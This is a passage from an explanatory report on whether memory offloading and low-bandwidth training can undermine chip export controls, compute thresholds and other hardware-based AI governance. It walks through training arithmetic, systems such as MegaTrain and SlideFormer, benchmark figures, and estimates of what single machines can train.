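# Can memory offloading and low-bandwidth training defeat hardware-based controls on AI?

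## What do hardware-based AI controls assume about how models are trained?

Hardware-based controls on AI are laws and technical measures that govern advanced AI systems through the chips used to build them. Governments restrict who may buy those chips, attach legal duties to models trained with a very large amount of computation, and have asked the owners of large chip clusters to report them. Researchers have also proposed building controls into the chips themselves. Chips are easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which are files that can be copied, because chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for governing AI through computing power, or "compute". Compute is detectable, because large-scale training takes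 thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and excludable, because a seller can refuse to hand over a chip. It is also quantifiable and comes from an extremely concentrated supply chain.

Two techniques challenge that case. Memory offloading lets one GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI training) train a model far larger than its own memory by keeping most of the model in cheaper memory elsewhere in the machine. Low-communication training lets distant groups of chips train one model together over ordinary internet connections. Whether either technique defeats a given control depends on which facts about training that control relies on, and most of those facts can be seen in a single training step.

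### One training step

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a stack of layers. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. Training repeats one step many thousands of times.

*The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an open-source book from the AI company Hugging Face, divides a training step into three parts. In the forward pass, the GPU runs a batch of text through the layers in order and produces predictions. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer back to the first and computes a gradient for every weight, which measures how much and in which direction the model's error would change if that weight increased slightly. In the update, an algorithm called the optimizer shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The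 usual optimizer, Adam, also keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, which are called the optimizer state. The gradient and the two averages add three numbers for every weight, which greatly increases the memory that training needs.

Training batches are large, usually 4 to 60 million tokens according to the playbook. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used about 60 million tokens per batch and 14 trillion tokens in total, or a little over 230,000 steps.

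### Counting the arithmetic

Regulators who talk about "training compute" mean the total number of arithmetic operations in all those steps. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on ordinary (floating-point) numbers. A simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains where the six comes from. For each token in the forward pass, the chip multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. The backward pass does the same kind of work twice, once for the gradients of the weights and once for the gradients that the layer below needs, which adds four more.

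Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. NVIDIA lists its Rubin GPU, now in full production, at 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. One Rubin running continuously at that speed would need 50 years. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, estimates that the same run would take 17 days on about 18,800 of Google's older TPU v5p chips at half their peak speed.

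The rule is approximate. It leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to the others. Attention takes as much computation as the rest of the model only when the model reads very long passages at once (around 64,000 tokens for a large model). For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token, only the weights in use count. The formula doesn't include the chip's memory or the speed of its links, so getting around a memory limit or a slow connection doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic.

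### Why large models train in one place

The first reason is that large models do not fit on one chip. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun et al., 2026) counts at least 12 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 8 for the two running averages the optimizer keeps. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs at least 840 GB for its training state alone. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* counts 16 bytes, because developers usually keep an extra high-precision copy of the weights, which raises the total to 1,120 GB. Nvidia's H100, which policy analysts commonly use as a yardstick, has 80 GB. Holding the training state would take 11 to 14 H100s, with little or no memory left for computation.

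Activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the chip needs again in the backward pass, also take up memory. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a 64-layer model with a batch of 4 million tokens, for which saving every activation would take 84 terabytes. Developers instead discard most activations and recompute them when needed, which takes some extra arithmetic.

The second reason is that chips sharing the work have to exchange data constantly. There are two common ways to divide the work. A developer can split the model so that each chip holds a slice of every layer. The chips then have to exchange activations in the middle of each layer and wait for them to arrive. Or the developer can give each group of chips a full copy of the model, called a replica, and a different portion of the batch. Each group computes different gradients in the backward pass, and in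 standard training the groups average them before the update so that all the copies stay identical. There is one gradient value for every weight, and this exchange happens at every step.

Such exchanges are impractical over a slow link. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that for a 671-billion-parameter model like DeepSeek-V3, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange would take about 8 days and the whole run about 5,000 years. The same exchange would take about 12 seconds through the network port of a single Rubin GPU, and a real cluster would split the work across thousands of ports.

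The table lists where a model's data can be held and the links it can travel over. The Rubin figures come from NVIDIA, the H200 server and disk figures from Yuan and colleagues, and the internet figure from Epoch AI.

| Tier | Example | Capacity | Speed, GB per second | Price per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM), packaged with the GPU | Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 19,200 | – |
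| HBM, previous generations | Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 4,800 | about $20 |
| Interconnect inside a rack | Rubin, NVLink | – | 3,000 per GPU | – |
| Interconnect across a data centre | Rubin, network port | – | 450 per GPU, both directions together | – |
| Host memory, attached to the server's CPU | Server with H200 | 2–4 TB | about 200 | $5–12 |
| Link between host memory and GPU | H200, PCIe Gen5 | – | 128 | – |
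| NVMe, fast solid-state disk | Typical server | 10 TB or more | 5–14 | about $0.10 |
| Internet | Home upload, 60 megabits per second | – | 0.0075 | – |

The bandwidth drops in this table vary widely. An H200 reads its own HBM about 40 times faster than it can pull data from host memory. Offloading has to work around that gap, which is narrower on newer machines. Nvidia's Vera Rubin board, for example, connects two GPUs to as much as 1.5 TB of host memory at 1,800 GB per second. A data-centre network port, counted in one direction, is about 30,000 times faster than home broadband. Anyone who wants to train over the internet has to cut the traffic by roughly that factor, find faster connections, or accept slower training.

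### Four kinds of control

Chip export controls restrict who may buy the hardware. The most important are the US controls, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS reviews sales to China case by case for chips below set limits on processing speed and memory bandwidth, such as the H200. It presumes denial for faster chips.

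Compute thresholds apply to the model instead. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. By the formula above, Llama 3 70B falls slightly below this threshold.

Cluster thresholds are based on hardware. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required cloud providers to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. A later order revoked it in January 2025, but, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it showed that governments can administer such a rule. A BIS rule in force since November 19, 2026 sets a similar size limit for data centres that serve Chinese-headquartered companies, but exceeding it triggers an export licence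 requirement. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked data centers" taken together. An operator must therefore count chips together even if they are spread over several sites networked to work as one.

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are the least mature of these controls. One proposal is on-chip metering, in which circuits count the chip's FLOP and halt it when it reaches the limit in its licence. Ansari surveyed 20 hardware-level mechanisms and put metering in the "requires R&D" category, since no working prototype exists.

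### Four assumptions

Hardware-based AI controls depend on four assumptions about how models are trained. These assumptions are reasonable, and for most of the past decade nobody had much reason to doubt them.

Hardware-based controls assume that compute is scarce and countable. Export controls depend on scarcity, because otherwise a buyer who is refused chips could get them elsewhere or accumulate enough weaker chips to reach the same total compute. Compute thresholds depend on counting, which is less reliable than the precise numbers in the laws suggest. Ansari found that the EU, American and British approaches all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Thresholds also work best when one developer does a single training run in one place, so that one set of records covers it.

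**A chip's memory limits the model it can train.** This assumption holds if all 12 bytes per parameter have to stay on the chip. It is one reason to control memory. BIS's limits include memory bandwidth as well as processing speed, and the American control list has a separate entry for HBM. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that ultra-fast memory often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. If a developer can keep the training state in host memory at a fraction of the price, the limit on model size goes away, but training from scratch would still take fifty years.

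Some hardware-based controls assume that chips on slow connections can't train a model together. Executive Order 14110 covered a cluster only if it exceeded limits on both computing speed and networking, so a huge collection of chips on slow connections fell outside the rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)*, a paper on building controls into chips, goes further, arguing that training across large numbers of home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible and that governance can therefore concentrate on data centres. Epoch AI agrees that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on internet training staying far behind the frontier, but it expects this mainly because enough chips are hard to get, and it thinks the bandwidth problem is probably solvable. The difference matters for policy because a clever algorithm could overcome bandwidth limits,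 while governments can help maintain a shortage of chips.

**Frontier training is concentrated and visible.** This assumption follows from the other three. If frontier training takes an enormous number of scarce chips, and the chips have to sit close together, then a few companies will do it in a few very large buildings, which are hard to hide. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest runs in mid-2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Electricity meters and aerial infrared imaging can detect loads that large.

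### Distributed and decentralised training

Power needs also give the biggest companies a reason to spread training across several sites, because it is easier to find several sites with a few hundred megawatts each than one with several gigawatts. So the techniques that let volunteers pool their computers over the internet also interest companies with more chips than they can power in one location. People use the same words for both kinds of training, and Kryś, Sharma and Egan proposed separate terms.

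In their usage, distributed training is a single run spread over distant sites, with a central organisation in charge. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres. Decentralised training is a single run on machines that a community contributes, without a central coordinator. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on GPUs on different continents. Their example of traditional training, by one organisation in one place, is xAI's Grok 3.

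Not everyone uses these terms this way. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* uses "decentralized" for a single 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, which Kryś and colleagues would call distributed training.

A company that splits a training run between data centres still has an address, accounts and buildings that use a lot of power. The problem for a regulator is probably that each site or cloud provider looks smaller than the whole run. In a fully decentralised run, however, there may be no one to send an order to. Peers would check one another's work cryptographically, and if some machines dropped out, the rest would reorganise and continue. As of mid-2025, nobody had built a fully decentralised training system. INTELLECT-1, for example, was a project of Prime Intellect, a startup with an office and investors.

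## How can a GPU train a model larger than its own memory?

A GPU works through a model one layer at a time, so it needs only one layer's weights at once. Qwen2.5-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 80 layers, each with 878 million weights according to *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (Yang and Wen, 2026). In the 16-bit format that GPUs use for training, one layer takes up about 1.8 GB, and an H100 has 80 GB of memory. The other 79 layers can stay in cheaper memory until the GPU needs them.

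In layer streaming, the most thorough form of memory offloading, the GPU never holds more than a layer or two at a time. Everything that must persist between training steps stays in host memory. At 12 bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 840 GB, and a large server has more than enough memory for that.

The 12 bytes per parameter are a planning figure, and actual memory use depends on how the software stores the data. An extra copy of the weights raises the total to 16 bytes. It is stored in 32-bit format because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit number. Yang and Wen's SlideFormer keeps that copy but still needs only about 12 bytes, because all the layers share one gradient buffer in host memory and the CPU makes the 16-bit weights one layer at a time, just before the GPU needs them. In MegaTrain, Yuan and colleagues measured 418 GB of host memory for a 43-billion-parameter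 model, slightly under 10 bytes per parameter.

### From ZeRO-Offload to layer streaming

ZeRO-Offload (2021), the most widely used offloading system, moves only the optimizer to the CPU. *SuperOffload* (Lian, Ruwase and colleagues, 2025) explains why that is the natural part to move first. The work of the forward and backward passes grows with the number of tokens in the batch, but Adam does the same few operations on each weight however large the batch is. So the GPU does the passes, the CPU does the update, and Adam's running averages stay in host memory. In each step the GPU sends 2 bytes of gradient per weight and gets 2 bytes of updated weight back. Offloading the optimizer cuts the training state on the GPU about eightfold, from 16 bytes per parameter to 2. But the 16-bit weights still have to fit on the GPU, and for a 70-billion-parameter model they take 140 GB.

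ZeRO-Infinity, from the same year, moves the weights as well, either to host memory or to NVMe disks. Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation*, credit an earlier system, L2L (2020), with fetching weights from CPU memory as the GPU needed them. So engineers have known for about six years how to train a model larger than a GPU's memory, but the training was slow.

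Lian and colleagues found that under ZeRO-Offload, the GPU sat idle for 40 to 50 percent of each step on Nvidia's GH200, which puts a GPU and a CPU in one package with an unusually fast link between them. One cause is gradient clipping, a safeguard that shrinks all the gradients when their combined size gets too large. The CPU can't compute this size until the last gradient arrives, so it waits for the GPU to finish, and then the GPU waits for the CPU to update the weights. ZeRO-Infinity stayed below 50 TFLOPS (trillion FLOP per second) on a GPU with a peak of 990, because it moved data in pieces too small to make good use of the link.

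### One training step in MegaTrain

Yuan and colleagues built MegaTrain, which came out in April 2026, around layer streaming. Host memory holds all the weights and all the optimizer state. The GPU holds reusable "templates" that contain the operations of a layer but no weights. A step goes like this:

1. The GPU loads the first layer's weights, runs the batch through that layer, frees the space and moves on to the next layer. Every few layers it saves the layer's output in its own memory as a checkpoint, and it throws away the other activations.
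2. After the last layer, the GPU computes the model's error and the gradient at the model's output.
3. The backward pass goes block by block, where a block is the stretch of layers between two checkpoints. The GPU starts from the checkpoint before the last block, loads that block's weights again in forward order and recomputes the activations it threw away.
4. The GPU then goes back through the block in reverse. It loads each layer's weights once more, computes the gradients, sends them to host memory straight away and frees the space.
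5. As gradients arrive, the CPU adds them up and applies Adam, while the GPU carries on with earlier layers.

Each weight therefore crosses to the GPU three times per step and each gradient crosses back once. Adam does little arithmetic, but running it on the GPU would add a lot more traffic because it has to read and rewrite the whole optimizer state.

A naive version of this would be slow because the GPU would finish each layer and then wait for the next one to arrive. MegaTrain's main remedy is double buffering. The GPU has two weight buffers, and while it computes layer 5 from one, layer 6 arrives in the other. The buffers then swap roles. Meanwhile, a separate queue carries gradients from the GPU back to the host. When Yuan and colleagues turned double buffering off, throughput fell from 266 to 183 TFLOPS, a 31 percent loss. Removing the pool of host buffers that receives the gradients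 lowered throughput by only about 3 percent.

MegaTrain also has to work around PyTorch, the standard software library for training. PyTorch normally records every operation in the forward pass and keeps the weights and activations on the GPU until the backward pass is done with them, so the GPU would still have to hold the whole model. MegaTrain instead schedules each load, computation and release explicitly. It also packs each layer into one continuous block of memory, so that a single large copy replaces hundreds of small ones. This achieves about 26 GB per second on a PCIe Gen4 link with a nominal speed of 32 GB per second.

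With this design, the depth of the model hardly affects how much GPU memory training needs. When Yuan and colleagues increased a model from 28 layers to 180, or from 7.6 billion to 43 billion parameters, the GPU memory allocation stayed at 3.83 GB and throughput fell by 20 percent. Wider layers do need more memory, because each layer loaded onto the GPU is larger. Making the layers five times as wide raised the allocation to 53.6 GB. That model was more than twice as wide as Qwen2.5-72B, so layer width isn't a practical obstacle for models of that class on a data-centre GPU.

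### When loading a layer costs no time

Double buffering hides a transfer only if the GPU stays busy while the next layer loads. *Horizon-LM* (Yuan, Sun and Ye, 2026), an earlier version of the same design, gives the condition that loading a layer must take no longer than computing its neighbour. This can be estimated for a layer with P weights, at 2 bytes each, and a batch of N tokens. The forward pass takes 2 FLOP per weight per token.

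time to load the layer = 2 × P ÷ link speed

time to compute the layer = 2 × P × N ÷ GPU speed

The load is hidden when the second time is at least as long as the first. P and the 2s cancel, which leaves:

tokens per batch ≥ GPU speed ÷ link speed

The size of the model does not affect the ratio of loading time to computing time, because a layer ten times as large takes ten times as long both to load and to compute.

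Nvidia's A100 sustained 122 TFLOPS in Yuan and colleagues' test with a 14-billion-parameter model, and its link has a nominal speed of 32 GB per second. At those speeds, loading a layer takes as long as computing on about 3,800 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words of text. For the 1.8 GB layer of Qwen2.5-72B, each step would take about 55 milliseconds. A more pessimistic estimate, using the A100's peak speed of 312 TFLOPS and the 26 GB per second that the link actually delivers, is 12,000 tokens.

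Newer hardware has faster GPUs and faster links, so the answer doesn't change much. The two Rubin GPUs on a board share 1,800 GB per second of bandwidth. If each gets a quarter of that, 450 GB per second, in each direction, it needs about 8,900 tokens to stay busy at its full rated speed. Lian and colleagues concluded from a similar calculation for the GH200 that four passages of 1,024 tokens were enough for a comfortable overlap.

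It is easier to keep the GPU busy during the backward pass because, counting recomputation, the GPU does three times as much arithmetic as in the forward pass but loads the weights only twice. Gradients move in the opposite direction from incoming weights and mostly don't slow them down.

Only the tokens in a single pass through the layers count here, because if a developer splits a large batch into smaller passes and adds up the gradients, the GPU has to load all the weights again for each pass. The GPU therefore needs room for the activations of several thousand tokens at once, which a data-centre GPU has. With a 7-billion-parameter model, MegaTrain fitted about 163,000 tokens into one GH200.

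Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train this way because the GPU may have to load all the experts, even though it does arithmetic only with those that a token uses. *OOM* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which picks 8 of 256 experts for each token. Those layers hold 32 times as many expert weights as any one token uses, so the A100 would need about 120,000 tokens per pass instead of 3,800. The paper's system gets around this partly by splitting the experts among several GPUs and partly by keeping some of them on the GPU permanently. On four H100s, keeping experts there cut the time per step from 8.5 seconds to 5.0 and raised memory use on each GPU from 11 to 65 GiB. GPU memory no longer determines whether the model fits, but more of it still makes training faster.

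### Keeping the CPU from holding up the GPU

The link to host memory is often not the slowest part. Yang and Wen timed the backward pass of a 14-billion-parameter model on an A100 server with batches of 32 passages of 1,024 tokens. For each layer, the GPU computed for 225 milliseconds, sending the gradients to host memory took 24, and updating the weights on the CPU took 152. The GPU's work therefore took longer than the other two steps combined. By the same figures, the times would be equal at a batch of about 25,000 tokens, several times the batch needed to match the transfer time alone.

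Unlike loading, the update happens only once per step. A developer who adds up gradients over several passes can spread the update's overhead across them, but the server must then store the running total for the whole model, and sharing one gradient buffer no longer works. Training from scratch typically uses batches of millions of tokens, so the update should add almost no overhead there. It matters more in fine-tuning (adjusting an already trained model), where batches are often small.

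CPUs have also been falling behind GPUs. Lian and colleagues put the GH200's GPU at about 330 times the speed of its CPU, compared with 60 times in the servers used to test ZeRO-Offload. Their system, SuperOffload, deals with this in two main ways. The CPU starts updating weights before it has checked the overall size of the gradients. If the check fails, it undoes the update and does it again. The GPU also updates the last few groups of weights that the backward pass reaches, since the next step needs those first.

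On one GH200, SuperOffload ran twice as fast as ZeRO-Offload on average, and up to 2.5 times as fast. On models small enough to fit on the GPU, it was also up to 67 percent faster than ordinary training without offloading, because moving the optimizer state off the GPU frees memory for activations, so the GPU doesn't have to recompute them. SuperOffload keeps more data on the GPU than MegaTrain does, which limited it to models of 25 billion parameters on one GH200.

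Yao and colleagues tried to shorten the wait at the start of the forward pass. In their hybrid system, MemFerry, the GPU computes some layers directly on weights in host memory while the weights of other layers are being copied to the GPU. This suits layers with a lot of data and little arithmetic, such as the embedding table that turns tokens into numbers. MemFerry was 1.32 times as fast as ZeRO-Offload on average and 1.68 times at best. The evidence is weaker than for the other systems, since most tests used models of up to 6.7 billion parameters on older servers with slow PCIe 3.0 links. The speedup also shrank as models grew, from 1.37 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.26 times at 6.7 billion, because larger models keep the GPU busier.

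They also ran a 13-billion-parameter model on Huawei's CloudMatrix384, where idle AI chips relayed data from host memory to the chips doing the training. Relaying data this way raised the transfer speed from 53 to 86 GB per second, but cut the time per step by only about 4 percent compared with plain MemFerry. Offloading also works on AMD chips, and Yang and Wen got more than 95 percent of normal training speed on one.

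### Adding disks

Host memory has been the cheap alternative to HBM, but its price is rising. The prices in the previous section's table date from the spring of 2026 and are almost certainly too low now. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that the market research firm TrendForce expected fourth-quarter contract prices to rise 10 to 15 percent for conventional DRAM, the technology behind host memory, and 15 to 20 percent for the flash memory in solid-state disks. According to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), the firm expects smaller increases in DRAM prices through 2027, which would compound to between 8 and 31 percent over the year.

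HBM isn't getting cheaper either. TrendForce expects the newest generation, HBM4, to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per GB. At that price, 840 GB would cost roughly $20,000 to $37,000, not including the GPUs. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash together will take up 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. Anyone who plans to replace GPUs with a few terabytes of host memory would be buying in the same market as those companies.

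Disks are the next tier below host memory. Under the overlap condition, an A100 running at 122 TFLOPS would need 8,700 to 24,400 tokens per pass to hide the time spent loading all the weights from disk at 5 to 14 GB per second. A large GPU can hold the activations for that many tokens, but a small one may not. Yang and Wen chose not to load weights from disk, so SlideFormer keeps them in host memory and can move only activations and Adam's running averages to disk.

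The running averages are better suited to disk, because the CPU needs them only once per step. For a 70-billion-parameter model they take up 560 GB, which the system has to read and then write back. That takes 80 seconds at 14 GB per second and almost four minutes at 5 GB per second. An A100 running at 122 TFLOPS could process about 23,000 tokens in the shorter time and about 65,000 in the longer. With a batch of 4 million tokens, one step would keep the same GPU busy for nearly four hours, so the disk traffic would add little to the step time.

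In Yang and Wen's tests, the full set of disk options cut host memory use by 60 to 80 percent and throughput by 30 to 50 percent. The memory saving is about as expected, since the running averages make up 8 of the 12 bytes. Speed rose almost in proportion to the number of disks, so disk bandwidth was clearly the bottleneck. Yang and Wen recommend moving the optimizer state first, and moving activations only for the largest models or when host memory is very short, because moving activations slows both the forward and backward passes.

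Other evidence on disks is less encouraging. Yuan and colleagues tried to reproduce Ratel, a system that fine-tunes large models from solid-state disks, on a GH200. It reached only 2 to 11 TFLOPS, while their own system, MegaTrain, exceeded 250 working from host memory. They suspect the disks caused the slowdown, but Ratel's designers might have made it run faster.

### How fast it runs in a data centre

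Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, a 120-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on a single H200 GPU with 1.5 TB of host memory. At 12 bytes per parameter, the model needs 1.44 TB, so it just fits. The largest model they trained without that architecture was Qwen2.5-72B, on the same machine.

The MegaTrain paper compares its system's speed with that of ZeRO-3, DeepSpeed's method of dividing a model's training state among GPUs, with CPU offloading turned on. On the A100, it also tests Gemini, the offloading system in the Colossal-AI library. The table gives sustained speeds in TFLOPS.

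| GPU and peak speed | Model size | MegaTrain | ZeRO-3 with offloading | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GH200, 990 | 14 billion | 264 | about 143 | – |
| GH200, 990 | 32 billion | over 250 | out of memory | – |
| A100, 312 | 7 billion | 128 | 36 | 53 |
| A100, 312 | 14 billion | 122 | 10 | 15 |
| A100, 312 | 32 billion | 114 | out of memory | out of memory |

At 14 billion parameters, MegaTrain is 1.84 times as fast as ZeRO-3 on the GH200 and 12.2 times as fast on the A100. The larger ratio mostly reflects ZeRO-3's poor performance on the A100's slower link, where it reached 3 percent of the GPU's peak. The Horizon-LM paper reports the same 12.2 ratio and the same A100 speeds, so the two papers provide only one piece of evidence.

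MegaTrain reached only 39 percent of peak speed on the A100 and 27 percent on the GH200. The GH200's link is many times faster, so something other than the link probably limited MegaTrain there. PyTorch's *SuperOffload*, a post by that system's developers, reports up to 600 TFLOPS on a GH200 for models such as Qwen3-14B. The two teams used different batch sizes and passage lengths, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a better-tuned system could come much closer to the chip's limit. However, SuperOffload needed four GH200s for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

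The most useful outside test of MegaTrain comes from Yang, Lin and colleagues, who compared it with their own system, OOM, on four H100s using the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. OOM was 2.5 to 6.6 times as fast as MegaTrain on passages of 4,096 tokens. On passages of 64,000 to 256,000 tokens, MegaTrain was also slower than ZeRO-Offload, whereas Yuan and colleagues had found it faster than ZeRO-3. The test was run by a rival team, and the setup did not suit MegaTrain, whose developers designed it for one GPU and list support for several as future work. Still, MegaTrain's lead over older systems can't be assumed to be general.

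Host memory limited model size in these tests. The same server had about 2 TB of it, too little for MegaTrain, ZeRO-Offload or FSDP2 (PyTorch's system for dividing a model among GPUs) to train a 122-billion-parameter model while keeping 32-bit copies of the weights. OOM trained that model at about 10,000 tokens per second on the four H100s, using around 1.6 TiB of host memory at the largest batch.

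### Fine-tuning and training from scratch

Almost all of this work is about fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues tested whether MegaTrain harms the model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 on about 276,500 mathematics problems. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 33.5 to 89.0 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version and from 37.6 to 92.5 percent for the 14-billion-parameter version. Models trained with ZeRO-3 and ZeRO-Infinity scored within 0.2 percentage points of those results. So did the 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary training on the GPU, which the paper reports only for that size. Yang, Lin and colleagues started OOM and FSDP2 from the same trained model and used the same data for both. After 500 steps and 16.4 million tokens, the two models' errors on unseen text differed by less than 0.1 percent. That is good evidence that OOM does the same computation as ordinary training, but the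 test used only about a millionth as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3 70B.

The speed results carry over to training from scratch more easily, because a step takes the same arithmetic whether the weights are random or already trained. Lian and colleagues timed SuperOffload on text from the Pile, a collection used for training from scratch. They also looked at the training from scratch of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, to check how often the CPU would have to undo an update. Gradient clipping, which would have forced the CPU to undo an update and redo it, was rare after the warm-up period at the start of the run.

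Model quality could differ in one respect, which is rounding error. In Horizon-LM, the CPU applies updates directly to 16-bit weights, and MegaTrain's 12 bytes per parameter leave no room for a 32-bit copy either. The 16-bit format has only two or three significant digits, so any change smaller than about 0.2 to 0.4 percent of a weight's value can be lost. This evidently does little harm over a short fine-tuning run. It could do more over hundreds of thousands of steps, many of them with tiny updates, but no one has published a run long enough to show whether it does. Keeping a 32-bit copy removes the risk but takes up to 4 more bytes per parameter, unless the software shares buffers as SlideFormer does.

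Yuan, Sun and Ye intend Horizon-LM for fine-tuning and similar work on existing models. They describe these jobs as needing little computation but limited by memory, the only constraint that offloading relieves.

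## What can one machine with offloading train in practice?

Yuan and colleagues also ran MegaTrain on hardware that a hobbyist could own, a workstation with 251 GB of host memory and two graphics cards, which they tested one at a time. A GeForce RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020 with 24 GB of memory, trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 at 30 TFLOPS, or 341 tokens per second. An RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB, reached 57 TFLOPS and 641 tokens per second. ZeRO-3 with offloading ran out of memory on both cards with a model of that size.

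The RTX 3090 couldn't hold even the weights of this model, which take 28 GB in 16-bit format, so offloading has removed the GPU memory limit. The MegaTrain paper gives about 104 GB of host memory for the 14-billion-parameter runs, but this probably leaves something out, because Adam's running averages alone should take 112 GB at 8 bytes per parameter. At 12 bytes per parameter the model needs 168 GB, and Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SlideDP*, a multi-GPU successor to SlideFormer, measured about 202 GiB for a similar model. Either amount still fits in a high-end PC.

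Thirty TFLOPS is only 21 percent of the RTX 3090's peak, and better software can get more out of a gaming card. Yang and Wen tested SlideFormer on a PC with an RTX 4090 (also 24 GB) and 256 GB of host memory. It trained models of up to 24 billion parameters almost as fast as training without offloading, and models of up to 90 billion when it also used disks. SlideDP spreads the work over several cards in one machine. On a workstation with four RTX 4090s and 1 TiB of host memory, it sustained 429 to 470 TFLOPS on models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and 240 on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

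### How long a training run takes

The newest gaming card with a good published measurement is the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on a cluster of these cards, and reports a median of 238 TFLOPS per card on 24 cards. The training used no offloading and did about 72 percent of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which the card handles twice as fast as 16-bit. So 238 TFLOPS is probably near the most that a single RTX 5090 could sustain on a larger, offloaded model.

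The table shows how long one machine at each of these speeds would need to fine-tune the named model on a billion tokens and to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Entries marked "about" in the tokens column are calculated from the speed and the model's size.

| Machine | Model | TFLOPS | Tokens per second | One billion tokens | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | Qwen2.5-14B | 30 | 341 | 34 days | 10,600 years |
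| RTX A6000 | Qwen2.5-14B | 57 | 641 | 18 days | 5,600 years |
| Four RTX 4090s | Qwen3-8B | about 450 | 9,810 | 28 hours | 700 years |
| Four RTX 4090s | Qwen2.5-72B | 240 | about 550 | 21 days | 1,320 years |
| RTX 5090, no offloading | Puro-2B | 238 | about 20,000 | 14 hours | 1,330 years |
| GH200 | Qwen2.5-32B | 250 | about 1,300 | 9 days | 1,270 years |

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 12,700 years on the GH200 and 106,000 on the RTX 3090, ten times as long as a run of 10^25 FLOP. To finish 10^25 FLOP in one year, a machine would have to sustain about 317,000 TFLOPS, equal to the output of more than 1,300 RTX 5090s. Pooling that many machines is a separate problem, because they would have to exchange data.

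Much smaller runs are also out of reach. Training the 14-billion-parameter model from scratch on the RTX 3090 would take 102 years with 1.1 trillion tokens, which is fewer than Luo and colleagues used for a model a seventh of the size.

A data-centre GPU would not help much with a modern large model. Lockwood's notes on Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, *mai 1*, put its pretraining (the initial training from scratch) at 30 trillion tokens and 3.76 million GPU-hours on 8,192 Nvidia B200s. At that rate, a single B200 would need about 430 years.

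### What one machine can train from scratch

One machine can train a small model. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) describes a 135-million-parameter model trained from scratch on one Nvidia L20. At the average speed of its first run, 10 billion tokens took about 72 hours.

Puro-2B is about the largest model that is practical to train on one machine. Its full training run used 1.4 trillion tokens and 22,514 GPU-hours, which Luo and colleagues price at about $6,900. The same run would take more than two and a half years on a single RTX 5090, or about four months on a server with eight of them. The trained model approaches the performance of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024, on Luo and colleagues' benchmarks.

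Offloading adds little to what one RTX 5090 can pretrain, because a model too big for the card's memory is usually also too big for the card to pretrain in a reasonable time. In a year, the card running at 238 TFLOPS does about 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP, enough to train a 1.25-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. That model's training state takes 20 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, which fits in the card's 32 GB. A 14-billion-parameter model does need offloading, but training it on the same trillion tokens would take the card 11 years.

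### What "100B on a single GPU" means

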